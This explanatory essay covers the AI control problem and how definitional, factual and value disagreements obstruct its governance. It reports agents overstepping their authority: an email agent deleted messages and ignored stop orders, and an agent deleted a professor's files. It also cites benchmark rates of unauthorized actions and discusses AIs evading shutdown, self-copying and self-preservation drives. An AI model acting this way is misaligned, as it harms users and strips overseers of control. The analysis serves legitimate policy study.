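# How confusion and political disagreement about controlling advanced AI obstruct its governance

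## Background: controlling advanced AI and the steps of making policy

The control problem is the question of how people can keep directing, correcting and stopping AI systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. Mathematicians and philosophers raised it decades before anyone could build such systems. Governments now have to decide what, if anything, to do about it, with conflicting advice. Researchers, companies and politicians disagree about what losing control of an advanced AI system would mean, how likely it is, and whether it is the AI problem that most deserves a law. The people responsible for AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI) have to work through that disagreement or wait for it to end.

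### An agent and an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself) called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, as TechBriefly (2026) reported, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her real one. Yue's screenshots, which Krebs on Security (2026) described, show her ordering it to stop by instant message. It did not stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

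In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was too large for the safeguard she had tested on a small one. A likely mechanism is compaction, in which the software condenses a working record that has grown too long for the model and can lose an instruction in the process. Yue gave the agent a clear limit, the agent overstepped it, and she could not stop it from where she was. None of this required the agent to be hostile or especially clever.

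Such accidents have continued. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Anthropic's Claude had deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes of University of Chicago law professor William Baude, who later recovered the files from Dropbox.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure the behaviour. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, turned them into 286 test tasks, and ran four AI models on them in 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Letting the models reason longer barely changed the rate (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The tasks are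 based on known failures and contain some pressure to overstep, and the test environment leaves the forbidden action open. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it is evidence against the idea that Yue was merely unlucky.

### Where the control problem comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He was concerned mainly with speed. People may be able to understand a machine's behaviour in principle but still understand it too late, like the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but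 send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. People who lack such feedback do not know when to use an off switch. Yue, by contrast, could see what was happening but had no working switch within reach. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

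Five years later the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellectually could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good still favoured building such a machine early, and the abstract of his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead urged people to delay human-level AI until they had solved the "control problem", a phrase the book brought to a wide readership. The computer scientist Stuart Russell then traced the problem to the way engineers design AI. In what his book *Human Compatible*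 (2019) calls the standard model, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. As Russell put it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, a person sent for coffee knows not to kill anyone or empty a bank account to get it, but a standard-model machine lacks that knowledge. Russell wants machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do, which would give them a reason to let themselves be switched off.

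Four terms from this history recur in nearly every policy debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend, and people disagree about whose intentions it should follow. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Misalignment and misuse call for different precautions, though one incident can involve both, as when an attacker plants a command in a document that someone else's AI agent will read. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious planted text (17.6%), so keeping out bad actors would have left most of the overstepping in place. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence, in research, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the US executive branch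 has also used the word as its official name for AI in general.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A verbal disagreement arises because people use the same word for different things, as they do with "agent". Zhang and colleagues use the legal definition, in which an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Russell and most AI textbooks call anything that perceives and acts an agent, including a thermostat. If a lawyer says that agents owe somebody obedience and an engineer denies it, both can be right. Their disagreement disappears once each replaces the word with a description of what they mean, but if they are drafting a statute together, they still have to choose a definition.

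People would still disagree about the facts even if they all used words the same way. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) adopts Bostrom's definition of the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", and grants that nobody has solved it, but he expects a solution. He argues that existing trends lead toward solving some technical problems, such as building a longer-lasting car battery, but not others, such as fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, and he places the control problem in the first group. He thinks people will be protected because machines will gradually acquire agency, the capacity to make plans and act on them in the world. Agar accepts that people could hardly stop a superintelligence that had formed the goal of exterminating them, but he denies that AI progress is likely to produce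 such a superintelligence. He accuses Bostrom of conflating these two claims.

The crux is how machine agency will develop. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Delay makes AI safer if Bostrom is right, but if Agar is right it also postpones the solution, which will come out of AI research. Agar's example of a clumsy agent was Watson, IBM's quiz-show program of 2011, which could name Christchurch as an answer but could not plan a trip there. OpenClaw, according to its website, can now check its users in for flights. It is hard to say whether that favours Agar. The damage to Yue's inbox was small, which is roughly what one would hope for if agency arrives gradually, but weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox had been a poor guide to what would happen in the real one.

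People can also agree on the words and the facts and still disagree about what matters, what risk is acceptable or who should decide. Zhang and colleagues open with an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. Emily loses nothing important, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because she had not authorized it, and they say the breach damages trust whatever the outcome. Most safety tests for agents check for tangible harm, so the agent would pass them. This disagreement about values changes which cases get counted. In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often where the act did no direct harm (20.8%) as where it did (17.9%), and a test that counts only direct harm would miss the first group.

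Actual disputes tend to mix all of these. Whether Yue lost control of her agent depends partly on whether control counts as lost if a person can recover it by running across the house, and official definitions of loss of control vary. It also depends partly on what the agent would have gone on to do. Someone who thinks 200 emails are too trivial for public concern may not care about either answer.

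### The steps a policy has to pass

Political scientists commonly break policymaking into steps. Someone defines a problem, the problem gets onto the agenda, officials choose a policy instrument, drafters write the text, and an authority enforces it. Real policies skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the scheme still helps locate where a disagreement does harm, because different kinds of disagreement affect different steps.

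Defining the problem is hard because people can interpret the same case differently. Yue described her case as a beginner's error, which suggests that users need better instructions. At the Mobile World Congress technology trade fair, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed it as a matter of accountability. Ahmed reports that she wants an audit of the whole chain behind an agent's actions, so that companies cannot simply blame the algorithm. A reader of Bostrom might see the case as a small example of the control problem and ask for limits on more capable systems. Verbal disagreement can stop a policy at this step, because people who all say "control" may believe they agree on one problem when they mean three different ones. Value disagreement can stop it too, since calling something a public problem means deciding whose losses count.

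Problems compete for attention to get onto the policy agenda, and factual disagreement has the most influence at this stage. Legislators who think a danger is remote will take up a nearer one. The outcome also depends heavily on the burden of proof, which determines which side must produce evidence before policy changes. If the burden falls on those who want a law, uncertainty alone can keep the subject off the agenda. Values also matter, because two people with identical forecasts may weigh a present harm against a possible catastrophe differently.

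If the problem reaches the agenda, officials must choose between instruments such as disclosure duties, licences, liability for damage or a pause in development, and they need to know which ones work. One possible rule would require agents to check with the user before they finish a task. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agents overstepped in 14.0% of cases when they consulted the user and in 21.6% when they did not. This correlation supports the rule only if asking makes agents more careful. Agents may instead ask in situations where they would have behaved well anyway. If the rule does work, officials still face a value question about how many interruptions users should put up with, and whether the state, the company or the user should decide.

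When drafters write the text of a law, earlier disagreements about what words mean take on legal consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier AI systems in its abstract as general-purpose systems capable of a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, uses nearly the same words for general-purpose AI as a whole, then narrows its own subject to the most capable systems. Researchers can work with this inconsistency, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to it, and a statute that copied the broader wording would cover far more products. Drafters often use a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity that substitutes for a direct measure of danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. This makes it clearer what the law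 covers, but shifts the disagreement to whether the quantity reflects the danger.

Enforcement needs even more precision. To judge their test runs, Zhang and colleagues had to list, for each task, what would complete it and what would overstep it, because instructions in ordinary language leave the boundary vague. They also had full records of each run. A regulator enforcing a statute that merely requires agents to stay within their authority would have neither such lists nor full records. It would have to argue about the meaning of "authority" case by case, establish what the agent did from records that the company may hold, and decide whether to punish a breach that hurt nobody. All three kinds of disagreement can stall enforcement years after the statute passes.

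### Two positions and a rival explanation

One response is that policymakers must understand the control problem before they can govern it. The main premise comes from *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, which describes a field that lacks clarity about its own research programmes. It uses the term "strategic parameters" for the facts that determine which interventions are suitable, such as how hard alignment is and who will build the most advanced systems. On this view, choosing a policy without knowing these parameters is guessing, and bad guesses can be hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. However, *Advanced AI Governance* does not itself ask lawmakers to wait, and it catalogues concrete proposals alongside the open questions.

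The same passage adds that waiting leaves society exposed while the evidence comes in, and it calls this pair of risks the "evidence dilemma". People who take the second risk more seriously hold that governance can and should begin despite disagreement. They can point out that laws rarely rest on a shared theory. Crawford, a researcher and an insurer might all support a duty to keep records of what agents do: Crawford for accountability, the researcher for early warning of worse failures, and the insurer to know who pays. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support one measure for different reasons without settling their differences. Either camp could cite Wiener, who wanted understanding to keep pace with the machines but also thought it might arrive long after it had ceased to be useful.

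Both positions assume that confusion is a large part of what obstructs policy. A competing explanation is that the main obstacles are interests, distrust and veto powers rather than confusion. A company that would bear the cost of a rule has reason to oppose it even if everyone understands its terms. A government may agree with its rival about the danger and still expect the rival to cheat. Where many actors each hold a veto, a single objection is enough to block a policy. The two explanations overlap, because opponents of a rule can benefit from confusion by keeping a definition vague or asking for one more study. In that case the confusion is real but is not the underlying cause of the obstruction.

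The two explanations predict different things. If confusion is the main obstacle, clearer terms and better evidence should change people's positions, including those of some who would pay for the resulting rule. If interests are the main obstacle, opposition should come mainly from those who would pay, and it should continue after the confusion is cleared up. At first sight, either explanation could fit the 2026 deadlock in the US Congress.

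## The different problems that people call the control problem

People use the phrase "control problem" for different problems, which call for different policies. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and closely related problems before offering its own. One calls for AIs that "will not do nasty things". Another calls for systems of any intelligence to stay "strictly under human control". A third concerns whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among much smarter machines. Meeting one of these definitions doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A harmless machine may ignore every order, and a society whose machines obey every order may still hand them so much of its work that people no longer matter much. A legislator who wants harmless machines will ask for tests of what AI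 systems do. One who wants obedient machines will ask for off switches, and one who worries about human autonomy may have to limit how much work people give to machines.

### Agents with interests of their own

Bostrom borrowed his version from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, someone who acts on behalf of a principal, has interests that differ from the principal's, as managers' interests can differ from shareholders'. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom identifies two such problems in any project to build a machine smarter than people. The sponsors have to get the developers to serve the sponsors' interests, and the project then has to get the finished machine to serve the project's interests. He calls only the second the "control problem". Sponsors can mostly manage developers by familiar means, such as background checks and supervision. Those means may fail with a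 machine that is cleverer than its overseers, since it may behave well during a test only because it recognises the test.

The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives three conditions for a control problem: the AI and the person who switches it on have different interests, the AI has a use for more resources than that person (or anyone equally weak or weaker) holds, and the AI is more powerful than that person. On a natural reading, all three must hold. Yue therefore never had a control problem in Gans's sense, because her email agent was not more powerful than she was.

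Bostrom's remedies fall into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, through restricted environments, off switches and tripwires. Motivational control shapes its goals. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. That is awkward for regulators, because an inspector can check an off switch much more easily than a machine's goals.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, defined the problem more narrowly in a 2018 blog post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If an AI buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still considers it aligned, because its knowledge was wrong but its intention was right. He treats such mistakes as a separate problem, which he expects to shrink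 as systems become more capable.

Yue's case shows how much alignment in Christiano's sense differs from control. If her agent deleted the emails because the software had dropped her instruction from its working record, the agent may well have been trying to do what she wanted but been mistaken about what that was. It would then have been aligned while she was unable to stop it. Christiano's definition also doesn't require the operator's goals to be good, so an AI that helps a burglar plan a burglary is aligned with the burglar.

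### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can benefit from a superior intelligence while remaining "safely in control". He thinks safety and control conflict, and illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it has some common sense and pulls over on the shoulder. Under what he calls aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it has concluded that the passenger could use a workout.

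At each step the car becomes more considerate and the passenger has less say over where it goes. When it stops at the gym, Yampolskiy writes, the AI is in control. Literal obedience is dangerous and full delegation removes the human's control, so he concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety. The example supports a trade-off between the two, but it is weaker support for his conclusion, because most passengers would be happy with a car that pulls over onto the shoulder. To reach that conclusion, he adds the premise that safety cannot be partial where human survival is at stake. Someone who expects failures to be survivable can accept the whole example and still think the problem is manageable.

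Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use this scale to define loss of control. They rename aligned control "intention-based control" to distinguish it from alignment, and say that developers have lost control when implicit or intention-based control fails, so that they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They exclude explicit and delegated control because each raises different safety problems. Their definition therefore excludes a car that drives to the gym without being asked, which Yampolskiy considers the clearest example of a human who has lost control.

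### Official definitions of losing control

Expert bodies that advise governments have mostly defined loss of control rather than control itself. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. This newer wording doesn't strictly limit the term to catastrophic cases, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it on the basis that it does. For example, a general-purpose AI that copied itself across the internet and then only played chess would meet the definition, because it would be outside anyone's control and impossible to recall, even though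 it would leave nobody much worse off.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sets a lower bar for loss of control, which it defines as an AI straying so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. The institute adds warning levels from 0 to 5. *Signals in the Noise*, which also quotes this definition, reports a policy practitioner's view that the term remains "poorly defined to date" and notes that a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control too.

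The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the United Nations' definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, a September 2026 press release for its first thematic brief. By this definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer reliably steer it, keep it within limits or switch it off. The definition sets no minimum for damage or duration. Yue's agent plausibly met it until she reached the computer, because her only remote means of stopping it had failed. The agent clearly did not meet the Safety Report's 2026 definition, because she regained control just by running to the computer.

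Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) would let both sides keep using the term "loss of control" by dividing it into grades. They rate each case by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A "deviation", such as the incident with Yue's inbox, is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and persistent. An official could then ask for an incident report in one case and an emergency plan in another without first deciding which of them counts as loss of control.

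Besides grading severity, the official accounts distinguish between two ways of losing control, a distinction that Uuk and colleagues take from the 2025 Safety Report. In active loss of control, the AI behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes both. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, named three conditions for loss of control in the panel's press release: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. These conditions fit active loss of control, but people can drift into passive loss of control with a system that has no misaligned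 goal. The panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does, however, describe misaligned agents as only "one possible route".

A study's scope limits what its evidence can show. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI resist people, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They acknowledge as a limitation that they left out the passive and delegated routes to loss of control. A regulator therefore can't use those 19 studies to judge whether hospitals or banks are becoming unable to check the systems they rely on.

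### Control without alignment, and alignment without control

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they complain that people often confuse control with alignment. They want to show that a project could solve either problem without solving the other, and they set out the four possible outcomes in a table, shown here with their ranking.

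| | The AI is aligned | The AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | Best: people can steer a powerful AI, and it promotes human flourishing | Third: the AI sometimes acts against human interests, but people can correct it |
| **People lose control** | Second: nobody can steer the AI, but it improves human welfare | Worst: the AI acts against human interests and nobody can stop it |

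If an AI is controlled but not aligned, it may do something harmful, and people must notice in time for the operators to change it or switch it off. Wiener's worry about the bottle factory was that they would not. The switch could also fail. Druzin and colleagues list several ways: the AI might disable it, might have copied itself elsewhere, or might run so much of the power grid and the financial system that stopping it would wreck the society it was supposed to serve.

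In the opposite case, alignment without control, a powerful AI looks after people who can no longer direct it. Druzin and colleagues admit that humanity would lose much of its agency, but they still prefer this to controlling a misaligned AI, and they describe alignment as a failsafe in case control is lost. Their ranking holds only if the alignment is complete and lasts. If it is slightly wrong, or goes wrong later, nobody can repair it, whereas people who control a misaligned AI can keep improving it. Anyone who expects alignment always to be partial has good reason to rank control without alignment above alignment without control, and to spend public money on monitoring and shutdown before the AI's values.

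Uuk and colleagues appear to deny that the second-best outcome can exist. They write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, so alignment is sufficient for control, though not necessary. This contradicts the table by Druzin and colleagues only because the two use "alignment" differently. Uuk and colleagues mean alignment with what the developers intend, and developers normally intend to stay in charge, so an AI that followed their intentions would let them. In the table, alignment means serving human welfare, which an AI could do while ignoring people's instructions, as the car does on its way to the gym. Druzin and colleagues use both meanings themselves, since their text defines alignment by "our intended goals" and their table describes it as human flourishing.

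Their "we" is also a simplification. If a dictator owns an AI that obeys him and shares his aims, he is in the best cell, but his subjects may be in the worst.

### Losing control with no rebellion

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this definition, the goals belong to people, and AI is only one of many things that can help or hinder them. The paper gives the example of a farmer who controls his fields well and has a great harvest, but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

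On one account, being in control has four requirements. A person or group must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides and intervenes. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. The parts of the organisation must also work toward roughly the same goals. An AI can damage any of the four, so humans can lose control without a machine gaining it. By contrast, in a "control inversion" the AI comes to control its controllers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) attributes that concept to the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

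This definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, it implies people have been losing control of things for as long as they have had goals. A term that covers both a badly run shop and the end of civilisation is little help to a government deciding where to start. Chin and colleagues respond that control exists at different levels and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up, so anyone using the term has to say who has lost control and of what.

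Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), make a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed humans. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to replace people, who then lose the influence they had because they were needed. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and may then write rules that speed up the replacement. People end up, in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This may happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring and strengthening human influence, and limiting the influence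 of AI.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. This distinction concerns how the damage unfolds over time, so it differs from the one between active and passive loss of control. A long series of incidents in which agents evade their limits, for example, would be both active and accumulative. The two types of risk also call for different policies. Licences for a handful of frontier AI developers might prevent a decisive catastrophe but would do little about harms that accumulate across thousands of ordinary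 users.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of this starts from the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades, as institutions learned to use them. They argue that there are other ways to control AI besides making a superintelligence share human values or having a person approve every action. Engineers already control powerful systems by auditing and monitoring them, building in fail-safes, and giving each component only the permissions it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI that followed instructions literally and recklessly would ever get much power, since it would first fail in less important jobs, and its owners would not give it more important ones.

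Yue's case is something of a problem for that argument, because her agent worked well for weeks on an unimportant task but failed when she gave it a more important one. The case fits the rest of their position better, since an agent without permission to delete anything could not have deleted 200 emails, whatever it had forgotten. They regard such a failure as an accident that ordinary precautions should have prevented, and they favour a policy of resilience, with many modest defences spread through society that keep working when forecasts turn out wrong. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies because they think concentration would make society more fragile.

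### Whose control, and how much of it

The term "human control" doesn't specify which people should have control or whom they should answer to. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during security evaluations in 2026, the UN's AI panel discussed misaligned goals. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the panel of turning a company's failure into a technical mystery. They argue that OpenAI did not oversee its own tests and should face ordinary corporate liability. Their concern is with the people who run the project and whom those people answer to, which Bostrom called an agency problem and thought familiar methods could handle.

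Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the same tendency in official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026, which increasingly separate AI systems from the people who design and develop them. He argues that if a definition leaves people out, policies that rely on it will have trouble assigning blame.

These critics have a point about emphasis, but they overdraw the contrast. The panel's press release calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident, and only then turns to the graver concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both problems can occur in the same case. If a company trains an agent that evades restrictions and then restricts it carelessly, a court can hold the company liable, and engineers still have to find out why the agent behaved as it did. The panel also addresses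 power. Its preliminary report of July 2026, quoted in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, discusses the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, which leaves most states dependent on systems they cannot "build, audit, or fully control". Those states already face a control problem, even if every AI perfectly obeys its maker.

Nearly everyone discussed so far assumes that more control is better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. As Chin and colleagues recount his argument, control over oneself is usually good, but control over others can be gravely wrong, as in slavery. If people build robots that are persons, or that resemble persons closely enough to symbolise them, complete control over the robots is morally suspect and a lack of control is unsafe. Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody needs or could have complete control. Limited but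 considerable control is enough, and employers and parents have that much over other people without wronging them. This resolves the part of the dilemma that depends on control being complete. It leaves open whether a humanoid robot is more like an employee or a victim, which is a disagreement about values that no definition will settle.

### One obedient AI under each definition

A hypothetical freight company rents an AI from a supplier to set prices, plan routes, hire drivers and negotiate with customers. The AI carries out every order, including an order to stop. But the managers approve its plans without being able to check them, the planners who once did this work have left, and a week without the AI would bankrupt the firm. None of the writers above discusses such a company, so the entries in the table are extrapolations from what they say.

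| Definition or position | Has the company lost control? | Policy that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Gans | No. The AI has no conflicting interests | None for this firm; precautions for far more capable systems |
| Christiano | No, if the AI is trying to do what the managers want | Tests of what AI systems are trying to do |
| Yampolskiy | Largely. The AI makes most decisions without waiting for orders | Limits on which decisions people may delegate |
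| Safety Report, active loss | No. The AI resists nobody | Monitoring for deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Safety Report, passive loss | Yes. Nobody can oversee the decisions | A duty to keep staff who can check them |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Unclear. The managers can stop the AI only by ruining the firm | Shutdown drills and a way to operate afterwards |
| Chin and colleagues | In part. The managers can set goals but can pursue them only through the AI | Independent sources of information and a manual fallback |
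| Kulveit and colleagues | Not as a single firm; an economy of such firms would have | Measures of human influence across the economy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No. It depends too heavily on one supplier | Continuity plans, audits and insurance |
| Tucker and colleagues | The managers and the supplier remain responsible | Liability for both |

This company would already comply with a law that only required a working off switch, since its AI has one and obeys it. A law against passive loss of control would make the company pay planners to do work that the AI does better and more cheaply. The managers therefore have a financial reason to prefer the off-switch law, even if they understand how the two problems differ. Even a purely verbal disagreement about what "control" means can be worth several salaries to the people regulated under the definition.

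Even so, quite a few of these disagreements are about words. Christiano and Yampolskiy could agree with every sentence in the description of the freight company and still give opposite answers about control, because Christiano is describing the AI's intentions and Yampolskiy is describing who decides. If they wrote "the AI means well" and "the AI makes the decisions" instead, they would have nothing to argue about. Similarly, the UN panel and the Safety Report agree that Yue lost her hold on the agent in her inbox and got it back, but disagree about whether such a brief lapse counts as loss of control. Uuk and colleagues narrowed their subject by leaving out passive loss, which becomes a mistake only if a reader assumes their study covers every kind of loss of control.

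The UN panel's unclear verdict on the company is harder to classify. Everyone can agree that the managers are able to press the button and that doing so would ruin them, so whether they "can" stop the AI seems to be a question about a word. But a drafter still has to answer it, and the answer depends on how dependent on AI a society is willing to let firms become. The case also meets only half of the Safety Report's 2026 definition, because getting rid of the AI would be extremely costly, but an AI that obeys its managers is hardly outside anyone's control.

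Other disputes would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Tucker and colleagues expect liability to make companies careful, while the UN panel fears that current training can produce goals that care alone won't remove. Experiments can provide evidence about which of them is right. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether competition helps or hurts a firm that keeps people able to do the work. Both could describe the freight company in the same words but would predict different outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the company to suffer for its dependence, or its insurer to insist on a fallback, and other firms to learn from this. Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to undercut rivals that still employ planners, until those rivals let their planners go too.

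## How far expert risk estimates differ and what drives the differences

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred. Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the chance below 1%. People in the field call such an estimate "P(doom)". Field (2025) cites both men in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and tries to identify the beliefs behind the estimates.

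### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They said how well they knew eight technical terms and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Several concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives eight of the nine statements, slightly shortened, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

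| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
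| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. They knew the AI safety literature better and were more likely to work on AI safety.

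These names may slightly misidentify what the disagreement is about. Safety researchers and industry respondents gave similar answers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge (3.71 and 3.36). They differed much more on whether people can always turn a misbehaving AI off (1.29 and 2.71) and whether existing methods can produce AGI at all (3.57 and 2.29). The average industry respondent therefore leaned toward expecting AIs that try to preserve themselves, but still thought the risk overstated. Those views are consistent if such AIs are far off or can be turned off. Expecting self-preservation is harder to reconcile with the same group's average of 3.50 for the claim that AIs will be tools without goals or drives. Some respondents may not have thought about these questions before they received the survey.

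The totals are also easy to misread. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a lobbyist on either side could quote the figure that suits them and leave out the other.

Field suggests that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but in the paper's table 21% is the share who knew it "well" or "fairly well".) Respondents who were more familiar with safety research were also more concerned.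 Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

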